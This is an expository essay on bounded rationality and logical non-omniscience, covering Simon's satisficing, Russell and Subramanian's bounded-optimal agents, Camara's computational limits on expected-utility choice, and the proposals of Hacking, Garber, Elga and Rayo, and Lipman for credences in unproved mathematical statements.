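Economists who spent time inside large American companies after the Second World War encountered the same distinction. According to Simon, they found that businessmen needed procedures for estimating marginal cost and marginal revenue, for example what another dollar of advertising would bring in. They did not need to be told to set the two equal, which is the textbook condition for maximum profit.

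Some of Simon's laboratory evidence is harder to interpret. In one type of experiment, subjects guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% 0, and the experimenter rewards correct guesses. Someone who always guesses X will be right 70% of the time. Almost everyone instead tries to find a pattern and guesses X about 70% of the time, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% correct guesses. The only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation.

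These subjects didn't fail for lack of computing power, since always guessing X takes no calculation. They may have been using a procedure that works well outside the laboratory, where sequences often have patterns. But it was still a poor procedure for this task. So a choice isn't rational merely because a process of thought produced it, and we need a way to tell good processes from bad ones.

### Arrow on inference

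*The Logic of Decision* (2010), a short Italian blog post, quotes Savage's proposal to extend logic alongside a passage by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's passage comes from his essay "Is Bounded Rationality Unboundedly Rational?" in Augier and March's *Models of a man* (2004), a volume in Simon's memory. He describes rationality as a process of logical inference, and adds that every computation is such a process. The process starts from knowledge of a problem and arrives at knowledge of an answer, meaning a way to handle the problem.

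Arrow applies this description to both the substantive rationality of neoclassical economics and the procedural rationality that Simon stressed. He takes the procedural idea from Simon and does not treat it as opposed to logic. He describes both the economist's perfect maximiser and Simon's house seller as drawing inferences.

Arrow thinks this raises the questions of what it means to know something, and in what sense a person can come to know some propositions by knowing others. Savage's theory leaves little room for either question, because it assumes a logically omniscient person, who already knows everything that follows from what they know.

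Consider again the man who sells 487 crates of eggs at $692 each. He might work out the total in three steps:

1. 487 × 700 = 340,900
2. 487 × 8 = 3,896
3. 340,900 − 3,896 = 337,004

After the first step he can see the total is below $340,900, so he would be foolish to bet that it is above $345,000, but he does not yet know that it is $337,004. By Savage's standard, he should have been certain of the total before he picked up his pencil. On Arrow's description, he comes to know it at the third step, and being rational consists of working through the steps.

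Savage and Arrow both connect rationality with logic, but Savage uses it to constrain the finished pattern of a person's choices, while Arrow uses it to describe how a person gets from a problem to its answer. Suppose that two people bet on 7, one because he has computed the digit and the other because he saw a 7 in a dream. Savage's postulates can't distinguish them, since they have made the same choice. A third person is halfway through a correct computation and turns down an even bet on 7. His choice conflicts with the postulates, even though he has reasoned without error so far.

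Describing rationality as inference doesn't settle which inferences a person should make. Someone who needs a digit of √2 could spend the day validly proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, and so on, without getting closer to the digit. One way to rule this out is to bring back expected utility and use it to compare procedures instead of individual acts.

### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian developed a version of this idea for computers in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They wanted a definition of rationality that researchers in artificial intelligence could aim for. Perfect rationality was unsuitable because no machine can achieve it outside trivial environments. For example, a chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but it might take 10^50 times too long and so lose the game on time.

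Their definition starts with a machine M, which can run a certain set of programs, L_M. A program l receives information from an environment E and produces actions, while time passes in the environment. V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. If the designer isn't sure which environment the machine will face, she gives each one a probability p(E) and takes the average. The best program is

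l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximises Σ p(E) V(l, M, E)

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs this program, or one of the best programs if several tie. A perfectly rational agent instead responds in whichever conceivable way maximises the same sum, even if no program on M can carry it out. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking time, because slow thinking lowers V whenever time matters in the environment.

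Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that sorts mail. It reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. They also give a numerical example, which we can apply to such a machine. It has three procedures for deciding what to do, and the quality of each is the expected reward from following its recommendation:

| Procedure | Running time | Quality |
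|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| r₂ | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| r₃ | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The machine runs procedures one after another and, when the deadline comes, follows the best recommendation it has so far. If the deadline is at 6 seconds, the best program runs r₂ alone and earns 0.5. If the machine ran r₁ first, r₂ would not finish until the seventh second, and the machine would earn only 0.2. Running r₃ alone would earn nothing. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program of this type is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the payoff by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure whose quality minus c times its running time is highest.

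Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and that a signal marks its arrival. A program that runs r₁, r₂ and r₃ in that order has no recommendation for the first 2 seconds, one of quality 0.2 for the next 5 seconds, and one of quality 0.5 for the last 3. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r₃ alone gives only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, although r₃ is the most accurate procedure. Running r₂ alone also gives 0.25, and no other order does better.

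With the 6-second deadline, the machine will missort some letters that r₃ would have sorted correctly. A perfectly rational agent would not make these errors. But no program made from these procedures does better on this machine, so the errors are not evidence that the program was badly chosen. This gives a definite meaning to Savage's suspicion that some departures from his theory are laudable.

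### Who finds the program?

The best program may be as hard to find as the best act. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, which can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules, but nobody knows which. A program's value on a given machine in a given environment is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. Bounded optimality therefore seems to move the requirement of logical omniscience from the agent to the designer.

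Russell and Subramanian reply that designers have control over programs. A designer can spend months on a program that will make millions of decisions, while a chess player has a few minutes for each move. Russell and Subramanian contrast this with I. J. Good's proposal that agents maximise expected utility while taking the cost of deliberation into account. As they read Good, the agent must find the best combination of calculation and action for each decision, which can be harder than the decision itself. A bounded-optimal agent only has to run the program its designer has chosen.

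This reply works well for the mail sorter, where the authors can prove they have found the best program. But they assume that the program is a fixed sequence of ready-made procedures, and that the designer knows the running time and quality of each one. They don't claim to have a comparable method for chess. They also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, based on how computer scientists judge the efficiency of algorithms on large problems. They can construct programs with this property whatever form the time pressure takes.

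Natural selection, rather than a designer, might shape how an organism chooses. In a footnote to the 1955 paper, Simon suggested that one could judge an organism's way of choosing by its survival value, but he did not believe that selection finds the best way. *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (Simon, 1978) points out that a system that settles down after many adjustments may have reached only a local maximum, which is better than everything nearby but worse than something further away. If the environment is complex and keeps changing, there is no assurance that the system is near even a local maximum. In his autobiography, as quoted in the blog post *Simon’s Models of My Life*, he wrote that natural selection "postulates satisficing, not optimizing," because survivors only have to be fitter than their losing competitors.

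Design and selection can therefore explain why an agent has a good program, but usually not why it would have the best one. The definition is still useful for comparing programs. For example, we can estimate the relative value of two chess programs by having them play each other a thousand times on the same computer and seeing which one wins more often. We don't need a proof or knowledge of the best program to do this.

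### Can a fast program obey the axioms?

Russell and Subramanian's definition leaves open whether the best program's choices would satisfy the axioms of expected utility. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studied which choices can both satisfy the axioms and be computed in a reasonable amount of time. The results concern people who face many decisions at once. For example, an investor who must choose between two versions of each of 50 investments has only 100 versions to consider but 2^50 possible combinations, or more than 10^15.

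Camara's main theorem uses the following assumptions:

- The person's choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function u.
- Some algorithm produces the choice from every menu, in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. That is, the time may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.
- Relabelling the decisions makes no difference. This is plausible for an investor, because a dollar from one investment is worth as much as a dollar from another.
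- The possible menus include every menu of one or two lotteries, and every menu on which the person can make each decision independently of the others. Each lottery has finitely many outcomes, and the menus list the outcomes and their chances plainly.
- P ≠ NP. This is the widely believed but unproved conjecture that, for some problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but has no quick way to find one.

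Under these assumptions, the utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision:

u(x₁, x₂, …) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …

The utility function u must also be symmetric and reasonably easy to compute. The person then behaves exactly as if they made each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Conversely, if u is a sum of this kind and is easy to compute, a fast algorithm can maximise expected utility on all menus of independent decisions.

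This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility can be such a sum only if she is indifferent to risk. An investor who dislikes risk cannot maximise expected utility on all of these menus in a reasonable time.

In an example from Camara, someone likes all fruit equally but can eat only one piece before the rest spoils. She chooses whether to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and makes the same choice for a pear, using the same coin toss. If she picks heads for the apple and tails for the pear, she is sure to get a piece of fruit. But if she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may pick heads for both and have a 50% chance of getting nothing.

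With two fruits she can easily see the solution. With many, the problem is as hard as a puzzle called MAX 2-SAT, which gives a list of statements such as "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C". The aim is to choose which letters are true so that as many statements as possible hold. In this example, making A and C true and B false satisfies all three. To turn the puzzle into a menu, Camara supposes that a random device will pick one of the statements. For each letter, the person chooses between two tickets, one that wins a piece of fruit if the letter appears in the picked statement without "not", and one that wins if it appears with "not".

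She gets at least one piece of fruit exactly when her choices make the picked statement true, so her expected utility is the fraction of the statements she makes true. Anyone who could always maximise it quickly could also solve MAX 2-SAT quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. The full proof extends this strategy to every symmetric utility function that is not a sum.

Camara also proves a version without symmetry, based on a stronger conjecture. In this version, a person may let some decisions depend on others. For example, she can plan whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat in each place she might live, and then decide where to live.

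Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, obtained similar results using Savage's own states and acts. In one example, an insurance company must decide which of many contracts to accept, and its utility is the logarithm of a constant plus the total payments. A greedy algorithm, which makes decisions one by one, taking whatever looks best each time, guarantees the company at least half of the highest possible expected utility. But if certain computational problems are hard, no fast algorithm whose choices satisfy the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of that maximum, however small, as the number of clients grows.

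This is a more serious problem for Savage than the fact that people can't compute everything. He could admit that people fall short of his postulates and still advise them to remove inconsistencies wherever they find them. But the insurance company may do worse if it insists on a procedure that never produces inconsistencies.

### What to do about the box

Camara's theorem has no implications for Lipman's box, because it is about how choices vary across all possible menus. For any single menu, there is a fast algorithm that has memorised the best option. Such an algorithm could contain an instruction to take the box, and would not need to compute square roots. The assumption about plain descriptions also excludes the box, since a plain description of it would be a label saying that it contains $200. Camara makes this assumption to show that choosing can be hard even when each option is easy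 to understand. It rules out, for example, a company that describes its profits as high if a certain travelling-salesman problem has a short enough route.

Bounded optimality has a similar difficulty if the environment consists only of this box. The best program takes the box immediately, whether the alternative is $100 or $190, because the box is in fact full. It makes the same choice as an omniscient agent without any knowledge or calculation. This hardly seems rational, since the program succeeds only because it never faces another box.

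The verdict is more sensible if the designer expects many boxes, each depending on a different digit, and one in ten of them is empty. Suppose that money is worth its face value, that the program knows how much cash is on offer, and that there is a deadline. The average winnings are:

| Program | Alternative is $100 | Alternative is $190 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the cash | $100 | $190 |
| Always take the box | $180 | $180 |
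| Compute the digit, then choose | $190 | $199 |

On a machine that can compute the digit before the deadline, the best program computes it in both cases. On a slower machine, the best program takes the box when the alternative is $100 in cash, and takes the cash when the amount is $190. A person with a credence of 1/10 in each digit would make the same choices, but the program needs no credence about any particular digit. The 1/10 is instead the frequency of empty boxes among those the designer expects. The drawback is that the verdict depends on which other boxes we include, even though Lipman's blackboard has only one definition on it.

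Simon's procedure doesn't require a frequency or a credence. The person in front of the blackboard can tell only that the cash will give him $100 and the box either nothing or $200. If he needs $100 for the rent, the cash is the only option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, so he takes it without consulting the mathematics textbooks. If he needs $150, the cash is not enough and the box may be empty, so he must either start computing the digit or lower his aspirations.

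Simon's procedure accounts well for the cautious person's choice, which looked foolish by Savage's standard. It works less well if a computer on the table could find the digit in one second. A person who is satisfied with $100 would still take the cash without using the computer, and would miss out on an easy $100. The procedure also includes an empty box among the possible outcomes, although the definition on the blackboard rules it out. The person includes it because he can't yet see that it is impossible, just as a chess player may hope to win a position that is already lost. Simon did not explain how much weight such a possibility should have.

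## Treating unproved statements as open possibilities

Simon's satisficer treats an empty box as possible but has no number for how likely it is. A credence would give him that number, but Savage's theory requires a credence of 0 in any false mathematical statement. Several philosophers have therefore tried to weaken the laws of probability just enough to allow credences between 0 and 1 in unproved statements.

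### What is possible for a person

In 1967, at the symposium where Savage raised the π problem, Ian Hacking proposed attaching probabilities to sentences. Savage's theory attaches them to events, and it treats every statement that gives the wrong digit as the same empty event. But "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 4" are different sentences, so under Hacking's proposal a person can have a different credence in each.

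Hacking then replaced logical possibility with a personal kind. A sentence is possible for me if I do not know it to be false. Two axioms of probability mention possibility, and he restated both:

| | Usual axiom | Hacking's axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | If it is logically impossible for A to be false, P(A) = 1 | If it is not possible for me that A is false, P(A) = 1 |
| Addition | If it is logically impossible for A and B both to be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | If it is not possible for me that A and B are both true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) |

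Before Savage's bettor computes anything, each of the ten digits is possible for him. He knows that exactly one is right, so his ten credences must add up to 1. A credence of 1/10 in each obeys both axioms. If he later proves that the digit is not 3, his credence in 3 must drop to 0, and his credences in the other nine must then add up to 1. The bread distributor's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain still violate the axioms, because he knows that exactly one of the two will happen.

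### Proof and observation

Hacking held that a theory of choice need not distinguish what people learn by proof from what they learn by observation. This was his answer to the objection that treating unproved statements as open possibilities ignores an important difference between lacking information, such as whether it will rain, and merely failing to work out the digit.

One of his examples uses soap films. Suppose a tent maker wants to know which surface stretched across a certain frame has the smallest area. She could solve the equations, or she could bend a wire into the shape of the frame, dip it in soapy water and look at the film, because surface tension pulls it towards a surface of minimal area. The question is mathematical whichever method she uses, and she will cut the same piece of canvas either way.

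Hacking's other examples include a binary multiplier, which multiplies numbers written in 0s and 1s, and a traveller on the London Underground. Someone who reads a product off the multiplier's row of lights has made an observation, but he has also learned some arithmetic. A traveller who wants to know whether he can get to a station with only one change could work it out from the map in his pocket or ask the guard, and he would take the same train either way. If he had to bet on the answer before doing either, it would be odd to call his uncertainty incoherent only because he had a map with him.

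This is convincing about choice, which is all Hacking needed. A mathematician has other reasons to prefer a proof to a soap film. A proof explains why the surface is minimal, and the film may have settled into a shape that has less area than similar shapes without having the least area possible. But the second reason concerns the method's reliability, which a bettor can account for with ordinary probabilities.

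### What the opponent knows

The Dutch book argument seemed to give Savage's side a reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently, because a seller who has computed the digit can sell nine losing tickets for a certain profit. Hacking replied with his own Dutch book theorem, whose result depends on what the opponent knows. If a person's betting rates break the restated axioms, an opponent who knows no more than that person can make a book against him.

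Suppose I know that A and B cannot both be true. My credence is 0.3 in A and 0.4 in B, but 0.8 in "A or B". An opponent buys one-dollar tickets on A and B from me for $0.70 in total, and sells me a one-dollar ticket on "A or B" for $0.80. If either sentence is true, he collects a dollar from me and pays me a dollar. If neither is true, no ticket pays out. He gains $0.10 in every case, and he can work this out knowing only that A and B exclude each other, which I know too.

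The seller of the nine tickets is in a different position, because he has to know which digit to leave out. A seller as ignorant as the buyer could still pick nine digits, sell a $10 ticket on each for $1 and collect $9. But he would expect to pay out $10 nine times in ten, so he would consider the deal fair. On Hacking's approach, the seller who has done the calculation is like one who already knows tomorrow's weather. Both win because they know more than the buyer, and losing to them does not show that the buyer's credences conflict with each other.

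*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the philosopher Ellery Eells later made a similar complaint about the usual Dutch book standard, that a bookie needs only one logical fact the reasoner lacks to exploit the reasoner. Garrabrant's group went on to build a theory that limits how long the bookie can compute.

Hacking described a scale of theories running from personal possibility, the weakest notion, to logical possibility, as in Savage, and he did not insist on the weakest. Under personal possibility, a person may know that all airport buses leave at ten and that his bus goes to the airport, and still have credence 1/2 that it leaves at eleven, because he has never put the two facts together. Most people would want to move at least a little way toward logical possibility and require a person to draw the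 obvious conclusions.

It is hard to stop there. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, ask what happens if a rational person's credences must respect every obvious implication, so that whenever A obviously implies B, the credence in A is no higher than the credence in B. Take a long argument in which each sentence obviously implies the next. Writing q for the person's credences, we get

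q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however unobvious the whole argument is. If A₁ sums up the rules of arithmetic and the person is certain of it, he must be certain of the last line as well. The pencil-and-paper method for square roots consists of very many steps that any schoolchild can follow, so a person who respects all of them must already know the 10,000th digit of √2. Limiting the length of the arguments doesn't help, since respecting all the one-step arguments is enough to produce the chain. Someone who wants a stable place on the scale has to limit something else, and one candidate is the stock of sentences to which the rule applies.

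### Sentences as sealed units

Daniel Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, restricted the sentences in this way to solve a problem raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour, who had pointed out that scientists often support new theories with old observations. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. On the usual account, evidence e supports a hypothesis h if P(h | e), the probability of h given e, is higher than P(h). But if a scientist is already certain of e, the two are equal, so on this account the drift could not have made Einstein any more confident in his theory.

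Garber thought that a scientist's confidence rises in such a case because the scientist discovers that h implies e. This implication is a mathematical fact, so a logically omniscient scientist would already know it and could never discover it. The Mercury case suggested that omniscience is not a harmless idealisation even in an account of how people learn from observation, where philosophers had tended to accept it. Garber also found the double standard absurd in itself. He argued that not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

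His solution depends on what we take a theory of credence to be for. If we want to build a robot that will do all of science, it needs a language that can express everything, and its states will be the logically possible ones. Garber wanted something more like a pocket calculator, into which a person enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand. In the Mercury case there are three:

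- h, the new theory;
- e, the old observation;
- "h implies e".

The scientist uses a sentence's meaning to decide what credence to enter, but the calculator treats each sentence as a unit and has no access to its meaning. A state is any way of marking the three sentences h, e and "h implies e" true or false, so there are eight states, and "h implies e" is false in four of them. Coherence relative to these states therefore allows "h implies e" to have any probability from 0 to 1.

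Garber did not want "implies" to be a meaningless label, so he added one condition. If A is true and A implies B, then B must be true:

P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B")

In the Mercury case, this condition rules out the state in which h and "h implies e" are true but e is false, which leaves seven states. He proved that the condition does not bring omniscience back, even in a language with infinitely many basic sentences. At least one probability function satisfies the condition and gives every sentence of the form "A implies B" a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology (true by its form alone) and B is the negation of one.

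For example, suppose the scientist is already certain of e and has these credences:

| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| h is false | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Her credence in h is 0.30. When she finds the derivation, she learns a logical fact and updates on it as she would on an empirical one. She drops the right-hand column, and her credence rises to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

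Garber preferred this to a rival model, in which a person who learns that h implies e sets P(e | h) to 1 and then restores coherence as best he can. Under that model, the credence in h can rise, fall or stay the same. When e is old evidence, P(e | h) is already 1, so nothing changes. Garber's own model gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the probabilities in the table, which the added condition barely constrains. If we swap the table's two columns, the scientist's credence in h still starts at 0.30 but falls to about 0.10 when she finds the derivation. Both tables satisfy all of Garber's requirements. He therefore showed how old evidence could support a new theory, but whether it does depends on the scientist's prior opinions.

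The condition is also weak as an account of implication. It permits someone to be certain that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A does not imply C. Garber acknowledged that the condition doesn't guarantee that the relation is a kind of implication at all.

Philosophers of science have long discussed his approach. Richard Jeffrey added to it in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, and preferred to call the problem one of newly explaining common knowledge. According to *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) and Sprenger (2015) extended the approach to theories that explain the old evidence without strictly implying it, but their solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Colin Howson argued that no solution of this type can work, and that ordinary Bayesian theory can handle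 old evidence without one. If Howson is right, the Mercury case gives us no reason to weaken the axioms, but Savage's bettor still gives us one, because his difficulty has nothing to do with how theories gain support.

### Keeping some of the structure

Treating sentences as sealed units with no logical structure is drastic, because it permits a person to give "2 + 2 = 5" a credence of 0.9. Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) keeps some of that structure. A person works with a local algebra, which is a limited collection of sentences and their combinations with "and", "or" and "not", connected by a limited set of inferences. The person's credences have to obey the laws of probability relative to those inferences only.

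Suppose someone is wondering about a very long number, n. Her algebra contains "n is divisible by 3" and "n is divisible by 9", and she can infer the first from the second. She can coherently have credences of 1/3 and 1/9, but she can't have more credence in divisibility by 9 than in divisibility by 3. She then adds up the digits of n and gets a multiple of 3. If she has never heard that this makes n a multiple of 3, she can't make that inference, and she can coherently stay at 1/3. When a friend teaches her the rule, her credence in divisibility by 3 has to go to 1. If she updates in the usual way, her credence in divisibility by 9 rises to (1/9)/(1/3) = 1/3.

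Leaving some sentences out of the algebra avoids the chain of obvious steps, because the chain breaks wherever the next sentence is missing. If all the sentences and steps are present, the person must accept the conclusion. What we may demand of someone therefore depends on which sentences we include, and it would be good to have a reason for choosing one collection over another.

### Watson's divided mind

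Elga and Rayo drew on Gaifman's local approach and tied the choice of sentences to what a person is attending to. They start with an example in which Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson, who has never thought about the problem, hears that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at the note. But standard decision theory treats him as already certain of the answer, so the tiny effort of looking would be wasted.

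The model gives Watson several sets of credences so that he can be competent at logic without being omniscient. A single set can't respect all the obvious steps without also respecting the long arguments built from them. Merely letting his credences be incoherent wouldn't make him competent, because nothing would then prevent him from being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

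Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a crossword. Two people are looking for an English word that ends in MT. One writes in "dreamt" and the other is stuck, although she knows the word and could spell it if asked. She can access the information for some purposes but not for others. Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table, which has a row for each kind of situation she might be in and a separate, fully coherent set of credences in each row. Her credence that "dreamt" is a word that fits is high in the row where someone has mentioned it and low in the row where nobody has. She should always maximise expected utility using the credences in the row that applies at the time.

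A logically competent person must have each obvious implication available in the rows where she is attending to the sentences involved, but no single row has to contain them all. Elga and Rayo describe the logician Gottlob Frege as competent in this sense. He understood the system he had invented and could follow any simple step in it, but he didn't notice that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed out the crucial step in a 1902 letter.

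Thinking then consists of moving one's attention and keeping what one finds. In a second story, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

At first Watson thinks the sentence may well be true, and any credence above 1/20 makes taking the bet look better than refusing it. But he can also stop to think, working through the sentence one piece at a time. The first bracket is true exactly when S is, the last is true exactly when W is, and the middle one denies that S and W are both true. He remembers each result as he moves to the next piece, and at the end his credence in the sentence is 0, so he declines the bet.

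The credences in each row are ordinary probabilities over possible worlds. Elga and Rayo place Watson's mistake, before he starts thinking, in worlds where words such as "and" and "or" behave differently. This lets them keep standard probability theory, but it makes Watson's ignorance look like ignorance of English. They reply that a mathematical belief need not be *about* language merely because people express it mostly through what they say and infer. This reply seems fair for Frege's case, but it is less satisfying for the digit of √2, since the bettor doesn't suspect that "square root" might mean something else.

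### Who pays, and why these rules?

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) list two existing replies to Savage: relaxing the rules about which sentences belong together, and Good's Stooge. In 2012, they explained why they would rather keep the usual laws and measure how far a person falls short of them.

One of their objections concerns how the bets would be paid. A bet in Savage's theory has a definite payoff in each state. Suppose a person using Garber's calculator enters "the digit is 3" and "the digit is one less than 4" as separate sentences. There is then a state in which the first is true and the second is false, and the person can give it positive credence. But nothing that could happen in the world would make anyone pay out on a ticket worth a dollar in that state.

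A decent reply for bets on digits is that the parties can agree to run a program and pay according to what it prints, which is how people would settle such a bet anyway. The printout is an observable event, so neither party needs a description of a world with different arithmetic. This does not work for all of mathematics. If the question belongs to a class that no algorithm can settle, the person who bet that a statement does not follow from certain premises may never be paid.

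Seidenfeld and his co-authors also asked why a person's actual uncertainty should follow any of these weakened algebras. A limited reasoner can overlook anything, including the relations that a given theory treats as compulsory. Elga and Rayo report an example from Sinan Dogramaci. A poker player knows that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. Under Elga and Rayo's model, her credence that it is an ace or a heart must be 16/52. Yet if she hasn't done the sum and says "about a third", most of us would not call her irrational. Elga and Rayo accept this and describe their model as a toy. They expect that what is obvious to human beings is too messy for a neat formula to capture.

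The example is just as awkward for Hacking. His addition axiom excuses a person from multiplying 487 by 692 but requires him to add his own credences without a slip, even if he is betting on a race with forty horses. Hacking could answer that his axioms, like Savage's, are a standard by which a person corrects himself, and that adding up forty numbers is easy compared with finding a remote digit. That is true, but it makes the difference between a mistake and an excusable gap depend on effort, and effort appears nowhere in the axioms. (Hacking did consider what a calculation costs, but separately.)

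Attaching credences to sentences creates a problem of its own. Suppose a pianist decides to press a key with the ring finger of her left hand. Elga and Rayo point out that one could describe this as using the second finger from the left or the fourth from the right. If she hasn't noticed that these are the same finger, the two descriptions may have different expected utilities, and we need a principle for choosing between them.

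### The box

Hacking counts an empty box as possible for anyone who doesn't know that the 10,000th digit of √2 is not 1. Someone who gives each possible value of that digit a credence of 1/10 can therefore coherently choose the box over $100 but turn it down for $190. Garber and Gaifman agree, provided that the person hasn't already included the calculation in the problem.

Elga and Rayo work out their model only for "and", "or" and "not". Extended to arithmetic, it gives the same verdict for a person who has never computed the digit. It can also describe someone who once saw the digit in a table and would answer correctly if asked whether it is 1, but doesn't make the connection when he sees f(1) on a blackboard. He takes the $190, but would take the box if the experimenter mentioned the table.

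None of these theories requires a credence of 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about relaxed axioms in general, which don't require certainty before a proof but also don't specify what the credence should be until then. Someone with a hunch may assign a credence of 0.6 to the digit being 1. He then values the box at $80 and takes the $100 instead. He would violate Hacking's axioms only if his credences in the other nine digits did not add up to 0.4.

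## Inferring what an agent thinks possible from its choices

Hacking, Garber and Gaifman describe what a person may coherently believe once we know which facts he has proved and which sentences he is considering, but they don't explain how an outsider could learn either of these. Savage avoided such questions by starting from choices, such as which of two eggs a man bets on. Lipman applied this method to the states themselves. In his theory, we infer from an agent's choices which impossible states it has in mind. These are logically inconsistent descriptions that the agent treats as possible because it hasn't seen the inconsistency.

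### Why not just add the impossible states?

Lipman thought a more obvious approach had three serious problems. That approach keeps Savage's theory unchanged and includes impossible states in the list of states from the start. For the box, we would list one state in which it holds $200 and another in which it is empty, even though one of them contradicts the definition of a square root.

One problem is that the agent would have to compare far too many acts. Savage's postulates concern the agent's ranking of all acts, where an act is any way of assigning consequences to states. For the digits of √2, only one state is consistent, so an act is just a sum of money. But if the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks that each could be anything from 0 to 9, Lipman calculates that we would need at least 100,000 states. Each act would then be a list of at least 100,000 sums. It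 seems odd to represent an agent's limited powers of reasoning by giving it so much more to compare. Gaifman and Liu, in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, later showed that Savage's theorem holds with a less rich set of acts than he assumed, but adding states still adds acts.

Some of the added states would also be unintelligible. Suppose the definition on the blackboard is f(x) = 200x, and the agent understands multiplication but doesn't realise that f(1) = 200. We would then have to add a state in which multiplication works as usual but 200 times 1 is not 200. By contrast, even if it rains today, we can describe a state in which today is dry without contradicting ourselves.

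Lipman's third problem concerns what the agent would prefer after learning something. Savage's postulates cover these preferences for every event, as when the businessman considers what he would do if he knew the Republican would win. If the list includes impossible states, the agent also needs sensible preferences after learning contradictions. Lipman imagines an agent choosing between envelopes a, b and c after learning that a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a. The question of which envelope it should take has no sensible answer.

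Lipman therefore starts with consistent states only. The agent ranks ordinary acts on those states and never receives contradictory information. The modeller then adds impossible states only where they are needed to explain the agent's choices, much as Savage derived probabilities and utilities from choices.

### Statements first, states second

The model begins with items of information, which can be English sentences or mathematical formulas. Two items count as separate even if they mean the same thing. The modeller specifies which collections of items are consistent. A state is a maximal consistent collection, meaning that adding any other item would make it inconsistent. The items in the collection are true in that state, and no others are.

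Lipman's example has three items: p, not-p, and "p or not-p". A collection is consistent unless it contains both p and not-p, which leaves six consistent collections:

- the empty collection;
- {p}, {not-p} and {p or not-p};
- {p, p or not-p} and {not-p, p or not-p}.

Only the two collections in the last line are maximal, so they are the two states.

For any consistent collection I, let S(I) be the set of states in which everything in I is true. Two collections I and I′ are logically equivalent if S(I) = S(I′). The empty collection, which represents an agent who has learned nothing, is equivalent to {p or not-p}, since each collection holds in both states.

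Savage starts with a single ranking of acts and derives from it what the agent would prefer after learning an event. Lipman instead starts with a separate ranking for each consistent collection of information. Each ranking describes what the agent would choose after hearing the information and doing whatever thinking it does. If the agent maximises expected utility over consistent states, its rankings must be the same for any two equivalent collections, because it averages over the same states in both cases. So if two equivalent pieces of information lead to different choices, the agent has missed the equivalence. This is how Lipman explains framing effects.

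### A remark about the weather

For example, suppose the bread distributor usually orders 700 loaves out of habit. A neighbour remarks that tomorrow it will either rain or not. This makes him think about the weather, so he gives each possibility a credence of 1/2 and orders 900 loaves. The remark changed his order even though it contains no information.

Lipman says that an agent recognises two collections as equivalent if they are logically equivalent and the agent ranks the acts in the same way after hearing either. He then looks for a larger set of states, S\*, that includes all the original ones and satisfies

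S\*(I) = S\*(I′)  ⇔  the agent recognises I and I′ as equivalent

where S\*(I) is the set of states in S\* in which everything in I is true.

The distributor doesn't recognise the remark as equivalent to hearing nothing, so S\* needs a state in which "it will rain or it won't" is not true. Suppose that his reasoning is otherwise sound. For example, if he has heard that it will rain, the neighbour's remark makes no difference to him. Then the remark is true in every state where "it will rain" is true or "it won't rain" is true, so none of the three statements is true in the added state. If we give each state a probability of 1/3, the following payoffs fit his choices:

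| State | Buy 700 loaves | Buy 800 loaves | Buy 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |
| Neither (impossible) | $21.00 | $17.00 | $13.50 |

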